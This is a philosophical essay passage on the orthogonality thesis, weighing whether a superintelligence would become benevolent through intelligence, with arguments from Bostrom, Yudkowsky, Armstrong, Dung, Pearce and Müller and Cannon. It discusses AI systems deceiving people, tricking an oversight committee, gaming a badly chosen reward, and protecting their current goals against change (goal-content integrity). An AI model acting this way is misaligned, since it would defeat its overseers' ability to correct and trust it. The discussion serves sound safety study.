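In the same paper, Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could be better than people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. He suggested that people who were unsure what to ask for could have the machine work out what they would want if they were wiser and had thought about it for a very long time. But he insisted that designers choose the machine's highest goal with great care, and he recommended friendliness. A machine without the goal of helping people could work out exactly what they would want and still not act on it.

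The 2003 paper says that a paperclip maximizer "seems perfectly possible" but does not argue for this at length. Yudkowsky gave two arguments for it in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). One depends on the number of possible minds. If a complete description of a mind can be up to a trillion bits long, there are about two to the power of a trillion possible descriptions. A claim about every mind, such as "all minds are kind", therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind is unkind has as many chances to be true.

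This should make anyone cautious about generalizing from human minds, which are a tiny sample, but it does not settle the question. An infinite range of possibilities can still exclude some things, as there are infinitely many possible triangles but none with four sides. Arbital raises a similar objection, that the argument would also show that some minds believe two plus two is five. Such minds may exist, but they would probably be bad at engineering. The benevolence inference concerns only very capable minds, and a sceptic can suspect that wanting nothing but paperclips would also make a mind less capable.

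Yudkowsky also argued that no moral argument can persuade every possible mind. Suppose a mind accepts some moral argument, and one of its transistors outputs +3 volts when it does. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. When this second mind hears the argument, a "little grey man" climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the mind rejects it. For the argument to convince every possible mind, something would have to appear from nowhere and stop him. Yudkowsky concluded that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds".

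He thought people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable inner self that reads the program and overrules the parts it finds mistaken. But an AI has no self apart from its program. If programmers write an AI that reviews its own code, the code they wrote does the reviewing.

Yudkowsky said he was arguing with people who believed in a moral principle that nobody would need to program because any AI would inevitably discover it, and with people who hoped that an AI free of human constraints would "arrive at virtue of its own accord". He included his younger self, "Eliezer1996", in the second group.

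The grey man example shows that no argument convinces every possible mind, but few people would claim that one does. They are more likely to think that a good enough argument convinces every mind that works properly, and a mind sabotaged by the grey man does not work properly. Answering them requires an example of a mind that works properly and is still unmoved by moral arguments.

### A planner with two columns

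A hypothetical machine generates plans and predicts how many patients each would cure and how many paperclips each would make. At first it can generate three plans.

| Plan | Patients cured | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 500 |
| C | 0 | 900 |

Three machines that make the same predictions can choose different actions because their goals differ. A machine whose goal is to cure patients chooses A, which has the highest number in the first column. One whose goal is to make paperclips chooses C, which has the highest number in the second. A goal can also combine the columns. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, provided that at least one patient recovers, chooses B.

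Now suppose an engineer makes the machine more intelligent, so that it can search through many more plans. It finds two new ones.

| Plan | Patients cured | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The machine that wants to cure patients switches from A to D and cures five times as many. The machine that wants paperclips switches from C to E and makes over a thousand times as many. Better search helps each machine achieve its goal but gives neither a reason to consider the other column. It also makes the choice of goal more important, because the machine that wants paperclips now leaves fifty patients uncured whom it could have cured, up from ten with the first three plans.

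The table also shows why wanting paperclips is different from believing that two plus two is five. Suppose the machine miscalculates and predicts that plan C would make only 90 paperclips. If it could choose only from the first three plans, it would choose B and end up with 400 fewer paperclips than it could have had. False beliefs put wrong numbers in the table, which is bad for an agent whatever it wants, but an agent can maximize the second column with every number correct.

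Arbital makes a similar point with a story about aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. They would also remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips. Arbital argues that if people can reason well about making paperclips for money, a machine that wants paperclips could reason about making them just as well. The strong form of the thesis, as Arbital calls it, is that an agent that wants a goal for its own sake has no more difficulty pursuing it than one that is paid to.

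The planner shows that skill at planning does not logically require kindness. But its designer gave it a goal separate from its predictions, and the two might not be so separate in a more complicated mind. Someone could still believe that, in any mind people could actually build, learning to predict the world extremely well would change its goals.

### Armstrong's arguments

Armstrong tried to answer this in 2013. He agreed that the thesis is trivially true of a machine with a separate, replaceable goal, but noted that humans and neural networks do not seem to have such a goal. He therefore used a looser definition, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

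Armstrong begins with machines that could exist only in theory. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it is given. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculations it needs. But Armstrong imagines giving something like it the task of designing an agent that could exist in the real world and would pursue some goal, G. If the design succeeds, a real agent can have that goal.

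Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some goal G, every such attempt would fail. Armstrong lists what else they would have to accept:

- A being with unlimited intelligence, resources and time could not design an efficient agent with goal G, even if it wanted G itself.
- A human society could not design one either, even with a million years, huge resources and a great deal of knowledge about AI.
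- A rich human society that was determined to achieve G could not do so, because such a society would itself be an efficient agent with that goal. The same would be true of any alien society.
- No kind of training, and no course of evolution, could produce a highly efficient agent that pursued G.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". He admits that they all follow from the original denial, so they are not separate evidence against it, but they show how much it commits someone to. If G is making paperclips, for example, a wealthy nation that badly wanted paperclips could not organise itself to make them, even though nations have organised themselves to do far stranger and crueller things.

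A defender of the inference might answer that the citizens would want paperclips only as a means to something else, such as wages. Armstrong replies that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming any less intelligent. The task is only an instrumental goal for them, since their real aim is to avoid being shot. But an engineer could build a machine in which a simple program checks an intelligent program's progress and threatens to erase it. The intelligent program's own goal would be to survive, while the machine as a whole would reliably pursue whatever the simple program measured, which by Armstrong's definition would be the machine's goal.

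He gives several other ways to give an unusual goal to a machine about as intelligent as a human. If people can copy a human brain into a computer, they can build a machine with any goal a human has ever had, including the goals of saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". Engineers could then push those goals further, for example by rewarding a copied saint for ever more saintly behaviour. They could also build a machine whose only goal is to frustrate another agent, even after that agent is dead.

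Armstrong thought the thesis was most vulnerable when applied to superintelligences that people might actually build, because the process of creating them, such as having an AI improve itself repeatedly, might rule out some goals. He distinguished two ways this could happen. Under Incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Under Convergence, all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals.

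Incompleteness would be enough to refute Armstrong's thesis, but Convergence is closer to what people who infer benevolence from intelligence usually have in mind. If Convergence were true, someone who wanted a paperclip maximizer would fail to build one even if they knew about the convergence and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts should all produce the same goals. If designers cannot give machines the goals they intend, one might expect accidents to produce a wider range. He also quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

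His most persuasive argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose an Oracle is connected to a less intelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The less intelligent machine queries the Oracle about what each of its possible actions would lead to, and chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they are a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. In the earlier example, the Oracle would fill in the table and the other machine would choose the column.

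If a defender of the inference says that a sufficiently wise Oracle would refuse to answer, they must accept that nobody could build a machine that answered questions accurately, whoever was asking. Every superintelligence needs to predict the consequences of its actions, so the defender would have to believe that only machines with good goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed.

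Another of Armstrong's arguments is weaker. He suggests that a large committee of machines, each about as intelligent as a human, could make a superintelligence pursue their goal by checking everything it did. He concedes that this would not work if the superintelligence were intelligent enough to trick any committee. He also admits that his arguments do not prove the orthogonality thesis for machines people could build, although he thinks they make the thesis much more likely. He defends only the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of those machines.

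### If some goals are impossible

Some people accept that superintelligences need not be kind but doubt that they could have almost any goal. Arbital notes that one version of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that changing it to want more diamonds in the world would not be easy. This does not contradict the thesis, which requires only that for each goal, some possible design can have it. But if every practical design had the same limitation, the thesis would be much less true of real machines than of imaginary ones.

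A reader raised a related worry in the comments on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post by Armstrong: the easiest solution for a machine told to maximize paperclips might be to alter its own count of them. Another reader replied that a machine could use a model of the world to choose the action that would lead to the most real paperclips, and that it would gain nothing by changing the count. The two readers did not reach an agreement.

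The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the thesis with Yudkowsky on the Arbital page. Yudkowsky was 99 percent confident in it, meaning that he thought a paperclip maximizer could think about 95 percent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources and could have equally good technology. Christiano thought 99 percent was far too high, even if the paperclip maximizer had to be only half as efficient. He suggested, for example, that machines that wanted only to reproduce and gain influence might have a fundamental advantage over others.

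Christiano's doubts about the orthogonality thesis do not support the inference from intelligence to benevolence. He thought that if very capable machines could not have some goals, human values were much more likely to be among those goals than maximizing paperclips was. In that case the orthogonality thesis would be false, but the benevolence inference would be even more wrong.

### Whether the thesis was meant to block the inference

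The post where those readers argued is also the best evidence of why the thesis was written. Armstrong published it after the journal had accepted Bostrom's paper. In it, he complained about people who ask of an intelligent AI, "why won't it figure out the right thing to do anyway?" He called this one of the most annoying arguments in discussions of AI and wrote that "we" were trying to publish rigorous papers to refer people to. He mentioned Bostrom's paper as one and was planning his own as another. He was in a position to know, since both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Bostrom thanks him in the paper for his comments.

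Armstrong opened an early draft of his paper with a note saying that he was arguing against the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He said he would consider the paper a success if it forced people who believed this to give reasons.

Bostrom's paper begins with a broader warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. He points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to other people, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. He also borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had apparently not asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an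 AI could be even less like a human than such an alien, which would have evolved and might care about food, injury and its young.

At the end of the paper, he lists values that people associate with wisdom and says we should not simply assume a superintelligence will have them. The list includes "benevolent concern for others" along with scientific curiosity, spiritual enlightenment, refined taste and humility. The inference to benevolence was therefore one of several he wanted to block, and the paper never singles it out.

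Yudkowsky has since put more emphasis on kindness. According to Arbital, the reason to talk about orthogonality is to support the claims that people can build a nice AI and that they can also fail, in which case the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". In 2016, his short summary of the thesis for the economist Bryan Caplan included the phrase "AIs are not automatically nice". These statements came after Bostrom's paper, so they are better evidence of how people have used the thesis than of why Bostrom wrote it. But together with Armstrong's post, they support reading the thesis as largely a reply to the benevolence inference, although Bostrom stated it more generally.

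### What a possibility can refute

The thesis works as a reply because a single counterexample refutes a claim about every case. Two is a counterexample to the claim that every prime number is odd, even though all the other primes are odd. Similarly, a possible superintelligence that is not good, such as a paperclip maximizer, is a counterexample to the claim that every possible superintelligence is good, even if nobody ever builds it.

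The same logic limits what the thesis can refute. If people eventually build a hundred superintelligences, the orthogonality thesis could be true whether all, most or none of them are good, because it is only the claim that bad ones are possible. A believer in the inference can therefore retreat from "every superintelligence must be good" to "nearly all the ones we build will be good" without contradicting the thesis.

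Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently in principle, but they may still go together in practice. Similarly, a professional basketball player could be more or less any height, but most are tall. The thesis's name can obscure this distinction. Statisticians often call two quantities orthogonal when they are uncorrelated, so a reader could wrongly conclude that nothing can be inferred about a machine's goals from its intelligence.

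*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* includes two small polls on how people understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. Some people in the first poll may have meant only that neither logically implies the other, so the results are weak evidence of confusion. But the essay also gives examples of confusion from published work, and it attributes the confusion to the wording of Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint", for instance, could easily sound like a claim about what is likely.

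The essay suggests several reasons why most real superintelligences might turn out well. Engineers overwhelmingly prefer not to destroy the world, so if a kind machine is about as easy to build as any other, they will mostly build kind ones. Or the easiest way to make a superintelligence might be to copy a human brain, and the copy might keep human motives. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks a machine that only calculates the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Both are claims about likelihood, and Bostrom's could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

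Ninety-nine good machines out of a hundred might or might not be enough, depending on what the other one could do. The good machines might be able to stop it if they already existed and were just as powerful. But if it came first and was far more powerful than people, it might kill everyone who could build the others.

Caplan distinguished possibility from likelihood when Yudkowsky asked which steps of the argument for worrying about AI he rejected. He agreed that AI systems are not automatically nice, but called this "a flimsy reason to worry", since humans are not automatically nice either. He thought Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AI systems have a "non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter.

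Caplan found the stronger premise plausible because he expected many governments to build nasty AI systems on purpose. This worried him no more than nasty governments already did. But the benevolence inference would rule out this danger, at least for superintelligences, because any machine intelligent enough would turn out good whatever its makers wanted. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a cruel government could get a machine with the goals it wanted, even a superintelligent one.

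## Whether a superintelligence would know what is right and be moved by it

Some philosophical theories imply that a cruel government could not get a superintelligence to serve it, because the machine would recognize that the government's orders were wrong and this would move it to disobey. These theories are the best support for the first three steps of the main argument: a smarter mind knows better what is right, this knowledge motivates it, and the motive outweighs its other desires.

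### If morality is real and motivating

The argument from moral realism and moral internalism has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would know which ones are true.
3. Anyone who judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right.

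Häggström considers a stronger version, the "Moral Realism Tall Order", in which moral knowledge compels a mind to act on it. He is sceptical of it, but concedes that it would defeat most of his own reasoning about paperclip maximizers. He had argued that a machine that gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which his opponents deny. He also remarks on how benign the universe would have to be if the Tall Order were true, since the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter tried to make the world better.

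Many philosophers accept at least one of the premises. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung points out that moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

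Three claims that many people find plausible cannot all be true: that moral judgements are beliefs, that moral judgements can motivate people by themselves (internalism), and that beliefs cannot (the Humean theory of motivation). Realists generally accept the first claim, so a realist who accepts internalism has to reject the Humean theory. A Humean who accepts internalism has to say that a moral judgement is more than a belief. On that view, part of judging cruelty to be wrong is being against it, and a machine could learn every fact about cruelty without being against it.

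### Kant and Hume

David Hume thought that reason discovers what is true and how to get things, while desires determine what is worth getting. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, thought that reason could set ends as well as find means to them, so some desires are irrational however efficiently a person pursues them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute to Kant the view that more rational beings have both better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it.

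One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and such a promise would no longer get him a loan. The man therefore cannot consistently want everyone to follow his own rule. Kant concluded that reason forbids the false promise, whatever the man desires.

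A paperclip maximizer could follow Kant's reasoning about lying. If it considered lying to a steel supplier, it would see that the lie would fail in a world where everyone lied. It would also see that it does not live in that world, so the lie would probably work. Kant's test would stop it only if it cared whether everyone could follow the rule it was acting on.

A Kantian can answer that any fully rational agent does care about what is right, because to treat something as a reason is to treat it as a reason for anyone in the same position. But a superintelligence might accept this and still not become kind. It could, without contradiction, want everyone to follow the rule "make as many paperclips as possible", even if people had to sacrifice their lives. Kant also held that nobody may use people merely as means, which would rule this out. But that principle already gives people a special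 value, and the superintelligence would need a reason to accept it.

If Kant was right, and if a more intelligent mind is also more rational in his sense, then making a machine more intelligent would also make it more moral. Its makers would also have less control over it, because it might judge the values they gave it irrational and reject them. But the second condition is a strong assumption, because Kant's idea of reason may already include a concern for morality, and a machine could become much better at planning without acquiring that kind of reason.

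### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom gives four replies to the argument from realism and internalism. He needs only one of them to work, because the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible.

Bostrom first replies with the Humean theory of motivation, on which moral beliefs cannot move anyone by themselves. If the theory is true, the third premise, as a realist understands it, is false. Many philosophers reject the theory, which weakens this reply, so Bostrom also explains how his thesis could be true without it.

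The machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral ones. Someone who gives this reply accepts all three premises and denies only that the moral desires prevail. A Kantian would object that it is irrational to act against one's own judgement of what one has most reason to do. Bostrom could agree and point out that the machine would still succeed in making its paperclips. But the reply does not work against Häggström's Tall Order, in which moral knowledge compels action by definition.

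Alternatively, the second premise could be false, because a machine could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. This is more plausible if those beliefs aren't useful for anything else. A machine with no true beliefs about heat would be bad at designing engines. But to manipulate people, a machine would need to know only what they consider wrong, not what really is wrong. A gap in its moral knowledge might therefore do little to limit its abilities.

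Finally, Bostrom suggests that people might be able to build a mind that has nothing like human beliefs and desires but can still pursue any goal. The second and third premises would not apply to such a mind, because it would not make judgements. Natural selection is a partial analogy, since it produced eyes and wings without believing or wanting anything. But selection is slow and cannot plan ahead, and nobody knows whether a process without beliefs could do everything a superintelligence could.

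### Future Tuesdays

Someone could accept all of this and still feel that making nothing but paperclips is too stupid a goal for a very intelligent mind. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, about a man who cares about his own future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he does not care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, the agony matters to him as much as it would to anyone.

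Parfit thought it irrational for a man to be indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, a preference he called Future-Tuesday-Indifference. Bostrom does not take a side, because he thinks the man could still be highly intelligent. The man could be excellent at predicting and planning, and use these skills to arrange all his dental work for Tuesdays, even if he lacked sensitivity to what Bostrom calls "objective reason". This is why Bostrom states his thesis in terms of intelligence and avoids the word "rationality", which some philosophers use for having sensible goals as well as pursuing them well.

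Critics of the orthogonality thesis sometimes use the same example against it, arguing that a vastly more intelligent version of the man would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. But the man already knows that the pain will hurt just as much on Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it. His mistake, if he is making one, is in what he cares about, so learning more facts would not necessarily correct it.

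The indifference can cost the man money. Suppose that on Monday he is due to have a slightly painful operation on Wednesday. He would pay to have an agonising one on Tuesday instead, and on Tuesday morning, facing agony that day, he would pay again to return to the original plan. A better planner might prevent this by signing a contract on Monday that he could not cancel, and would then have the agonising operation. His greater intelligence would make him better at getting what he wanted on Monday, which was a terrible thing to want. A paperclip maximizer would not even have this problem, because it wants the same thing every day.

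### Amoralist machines

Dung argues that internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, even if a sincere moral judgement always motivates. He assumes this strong version, rather than the weaker, conditional ones, to make his task harder.

His reason is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not predict what a mind will do after studying ethics. Every bachelor is unmarried, but this is no reason to expect a particular bachelor to stay single. If he marries, people will stop calling him a bachelor. Similarly, if a machine kills people, internalists will stop calling its moral statements judgements.

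Internalists have several explanations of what such a machine, or a human amoralist, is doing instead of making moral judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people sometimes use "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean only that others would call an act right. Other philosophers think that amoralists lack full competence with moral words. On all these accounts, as Dung points out, the amoralist's judgements fail to qualify as moral because they do not motivate, not because the amoralist lacks intelligence. Making a machine more intelligent would therefore not necessarily help.

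The argument from realism and internalism needs a single kind of moral knowledge that intelligence is sure to produce and that is sure to motivate. A superintelligence would probably know what is right in the sense of being able to give and defend the right answers, but that knowledge might not motivate it. If knowing what is right is instead defined to include being motivated by it, intelligence might not be enough for knowing.

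A moral realist might believe that seeing that an act is wrong makes a mind want to avoid it, much as seeing that a proof is valid makes a mathematician accept the theorem. Dung's point about definitions does not refute this claim, because the claim is about how minds work. But that means it needs evidence, and human amoralists are evidence against it. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples of amoralists.

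Two philosophical papers from 2026 also leave room for an amoralist machine. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that to have an ethics of its own, beyond the one its designers gave it, an AI would need three capacities: to work out moral principles for itself, to intend to follow them, and to revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Because the first two are separate conditions, a machine might derive a complete moral theory without intending to live by it.

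Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful and considers it possible for an AI to come to share people's moral values by discovering them for itself. But Sekatskaya expects this to fail if people use those values to control the AI, because an autonomous agent would not willingly keep norms that others had used against it. If so, a machine could discover what is right and be motivated to do it, but other motives, arising from how people had treated it, could override that one.

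### Whether a good reasoner would be good at ethics

Critics of the orthogonality thesis have a good case for the first step of the main argument. Ethical reasoning uses many of the same skills as other reasoning, such as foreseeing consequences, noticing contradictions and recognising one's own bias. It would be odd if a mind that outdid people at physics, law and strategy were worse at ethics.

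In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg was perhaps the most striking exception. Most leading researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish and had reason to leave regardless of their moral insight. But Dung accepts the general point that, other things being equal, a more intelligent person should be better at moral reasoning.

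Lu compares moral skill with skill at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo first learned with help from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. They found strategies that professional players now study. A machine might likewise find moral principles that nobody had thought of but that people would accept once they understood them.

AlphaGo chooses the move it calculates is most likely to win, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Ethics has no agreed standard of this kind. A superintelligence could remove every contradiction from its moral beliefs, but incompatible moralities can each be consistent. For example, animal suffering might matter in one and not in another. The machine could not choose between them by consistency alone, so it might need to start with roughly the right moral beliefs.

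Dung does not rely on this difficulty. He is willing to grant that a superintelligence would be better than anyone else at answering moral questions, because the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and a machine would usually have a reason to keep the ones it had. He compares the machine to someone who wants their football team to win, who can easily imagine supporting the other side but would make their own team less likely to win by switching. So even if the critics were entirely right about moral reasoning, they would have established only the first step, that a superintelligence would know what is right.

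### A mind that feels what others feel

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce tries to derive motivation from knowledge without assuming that moral beliefs motivate. He starts with sociopaths, some of whom score highly on IQ tests. They know that their victims suffer, but they don't care. Pearce argues that they don't fully understand the suffering, because they have a formal description of the victim's pain but no accurate representation of what it is like. Since the pain is an objective feature of the world, he considers this an intellectual failure as well as a moral one. Ordinary people share it to some degree, and he suggests that by the standards of a better mind "we're all quasi-sociopaths".

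Pearce's "full-spectrum superintelligence" would not have this limitation. He compares it to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. With a far more powerful version of this ability, it would feel everyone's pain as its own, so it could not hurt anyone wantonly. Pearce does not, however, expect it to favour humans in particular.

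Pearce's argument is compatible with Hume's theory, which makes it harder to dismiss than the argument from internalism. Pain normally comes with a desire for it to stop. If understanding someone's pain means feeling it, then a mind that understands the pain already has the desire that Humeans say it needs in order to be moved. The argument also requires only that there are facts about what others feel, not that there are moral facts.

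But a machine might understand people well enough for its purposes without feeling anything. G Gordon Worley III objected in a comment on the essay that humans empathise because they model others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. A superintelligence might model people in some other way. A vet can tell from a snake's behaviour that it is in pain, and treat it, without knowing what being a snake is like. Even a machine that felt people's pain might prefer to switch the feeling off, as a person might turn off a distressing film, unless it also wanted to go on understanding them.

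Pearce allows for a powerful machine that feels nothing. He writes that someone might program it to fill the universe with happiness or misery, and that it would have no insight into what it was doing. Another commenter, who defended Pearce against Worley, agreed that an unconscious AI could take over the world, but argued that it still could not explore new kinds of conscious experience. This limits its understanding but would not prevent it from designing weapons. Pearce's conclusion therefore applies to minds with a special capacity for feeling, and a machine could be a superintelligence in the instrumental sense without that capacity.

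*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) also connects empathy with morality, but argues that people must provide the empathy. It traces human morality to the bond between mothers and their young, which gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. A machine has no such history, so the paper recommends building self-awareness and empathy into a superintelligence throughout its development. According to the paper, altruism would follow from these capacities, whereas Pearce expects any complete intelligence to have them already.

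### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon instead claim that the usual argument for AI risk is invalid. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could end humanity. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion does not follow.

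They argue that intelligence in the first premise has to be general, like a human's but greater, because a narrower machine would not escape control. In the second premise, it has to be instrumental, the skill of reaching a given goal. A generally intelligent mind could also reflect on its goals, as people do, so the second premise would need new arguments to apply to such a mind.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They call this moving between frames. An adult playing chess with a young child also does this by realising that the point is for both to enjoy the game and letting the child win. A chess program considers only the board, and they argue that to become dangerous,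 it would have to step outside that frame and think about its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology. They doubt that a machine could do this without also being able to question its goals.

Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a superintelligent Go program might have. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that dominating the world would improve its chances. But they apparently do not expect it to realise that world domination might cause suffering, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first two thoughts but not the last two.

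Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought a person can, but would not have to conclude that it was true. If "utility" means winning at Go, for example, killing everyone has no negative utility as long as it does not affect the machine's games. The critics presumably mean something more objective, so he tries two other definitions, under which an act has negative utility if it breaks the Ten Commandments or if it reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. The machine could agree that killing everyone would do both and still not care. To show that it would care, the critics would need the argument from realism and internalism.

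Their own example of a general who gives up a battle to win the war also supports a distinction between the two kinds of thought. A Go program that moves from thinking about the board to thinking about its electricity supply can still apply the same test of whether something would help it win. Asking whether winning is worthwhile requires a different test, which the machine may lack. A human general might have one, because generals also care about their soldiers, their families and their own consciences.

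Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might repair the risk argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could never improve a machine's goals. They object that people who warn about AI have not stated or defended this assumption. The second is that a superintelligence might know what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They doubt that this is possible, and point out that anyone who assumed it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. But that does not make the danger smaller. The risk argument needs only a superintelligence with harmful goals, so it could survive even if many other combinations of intelligence and goals were impossible.

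Defining intelligence narrowly therefore answers Müller and Cannon. They grant that a machine with superhuman instrumental intelligence is possible, and that it could do great harm if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that it would count as a general superintelligence, but it would be equally dangerous whether or not it did.

But the definition cannot show that intelligence and goals would develop separately in real minds, so it gives no reason to dismiss evidence that they develop together.

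### Whether learning brings good goals with it

Railton proposes that responding properly to evidence and responding properly to ethical considerations may have a common basis. This is a claim about how minds develop, and he supports it with evidence that psychopaths have problems with thinking as well as with morality. Dung answers him as he answers Müller and Cannon, by distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation. That answer may be inadequate, because if responding properly to someone's distress includes wanting to help, then Railton's proposal is about goals too, and only evidence about how minds learn could refute it.

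*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that the paperclip scenario is "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper attributes this assumption to classical decision theory, whose equations represent what an agent knows and what it values with independent sets of variables. The warning is fair, since a convenient way of writing equations is not evidence about how real minds work. But it does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible.

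Dung says a critic who wants to undermine the thesis must show that a mind cannot have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals. He thinks current AI gives some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible, and its designers choose what earns reward. This method works for almost any reward that does not come too rarely. A large and sophisticated system can learn, in effect, to pursue only a high score in a video game.

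Some systems have become very good at getting rewards that their designers chose badly. Dung mentions a game-playing AI that collected points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Its skill did not lead it to a more sensible goal. This is an example of the separation between intelligence and goals that the orthogonality thesis predicts, although the system and its world were simple.

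Dung leaves open whether designers could also use almost any reward to produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A machine that learned only from points in a racing game might never learn enough about people to deceive them. If only some rewards produce broad ability, then broad ability limits which goals a machine can have. Dung adds that his reasoning might not apply to systems trained in other ways, such as by imitating examples, because it is harder to say what their final goals are, or whether they have any.

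Even a limit of this kind might not make kindness more likely. For example, broad ability might require rewarding a machine for exploring new situations or for accurately predicting what people will do. The machine could learn to want both without wanting anyone to be well.

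## Whether a superintelligence would give up a bad goal on reflection

Many people find it hard to believe that a mind could be clever enough to remake the world and still want only paperclips. They expect it would eventually decide the goal was foolish and drop it, the way people reconsider and leave a career or a religion.

A mind can judge its goals only by standards it already has, as Fabulich argued against Yudkowsky. A superintelligence could study its own construction and learn that it wants paperclips only because a programmer made a mistake, but it might still want them. Parents who learn that they love their children because natural selection favoured animals that loved their young usually go on loving them.

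### How a machine would judge the change

The main argument that a superintelligence would keep its goal is Bostrom's principle of goal-content integrity, the instrumental reason an agent has to protect its present final goals. For a paperclip maximizer that is considering whether to become kind, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Rewriting its own goal is an action like any other, so the machine predicts what would follow.
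2. It predicts that its future self would act on the new goal.
3. It scores that future by the goal it has now, since it does not yet have the other one.
4. It compares this score with the score for keeping its goal, and chooses the higher.

Suppose it makes these predictions:

| Option | Paperclips made | People living good lives |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1 trillion | 0 |
| Adopt kindness | 1 billion | 8 billion |

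A kind machine would make only as many paperclips as people could use, so a paperclip maximizer that became kind would make 999 billion fewer. The maximizer scores its options only by the number of paperclips, however accurately it fills in the last column. A kind machine with the same table would refuse to become a paperclip maximizer, because it would also judge the change by its current goal. Goal-content integrity therefore protects good and bad goals equally.

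The second and third steps could fail. A machine that did not foresee how a new goal would change its behaviour might rewrite itself carelessly. A machine that scored each future by the goal it would have in that future would adopt a goal that was easy to satisfy, such as wanting two and two to make four. Both machines would probably lose their original goals, but neither would be particularly likely to become kind.

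Bostrom considers goal-content integrity even more fundamental than survival for software. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as the others have the same goals. People tend to put survival first because it is usually one of their final goals.

### Omohundro's argument

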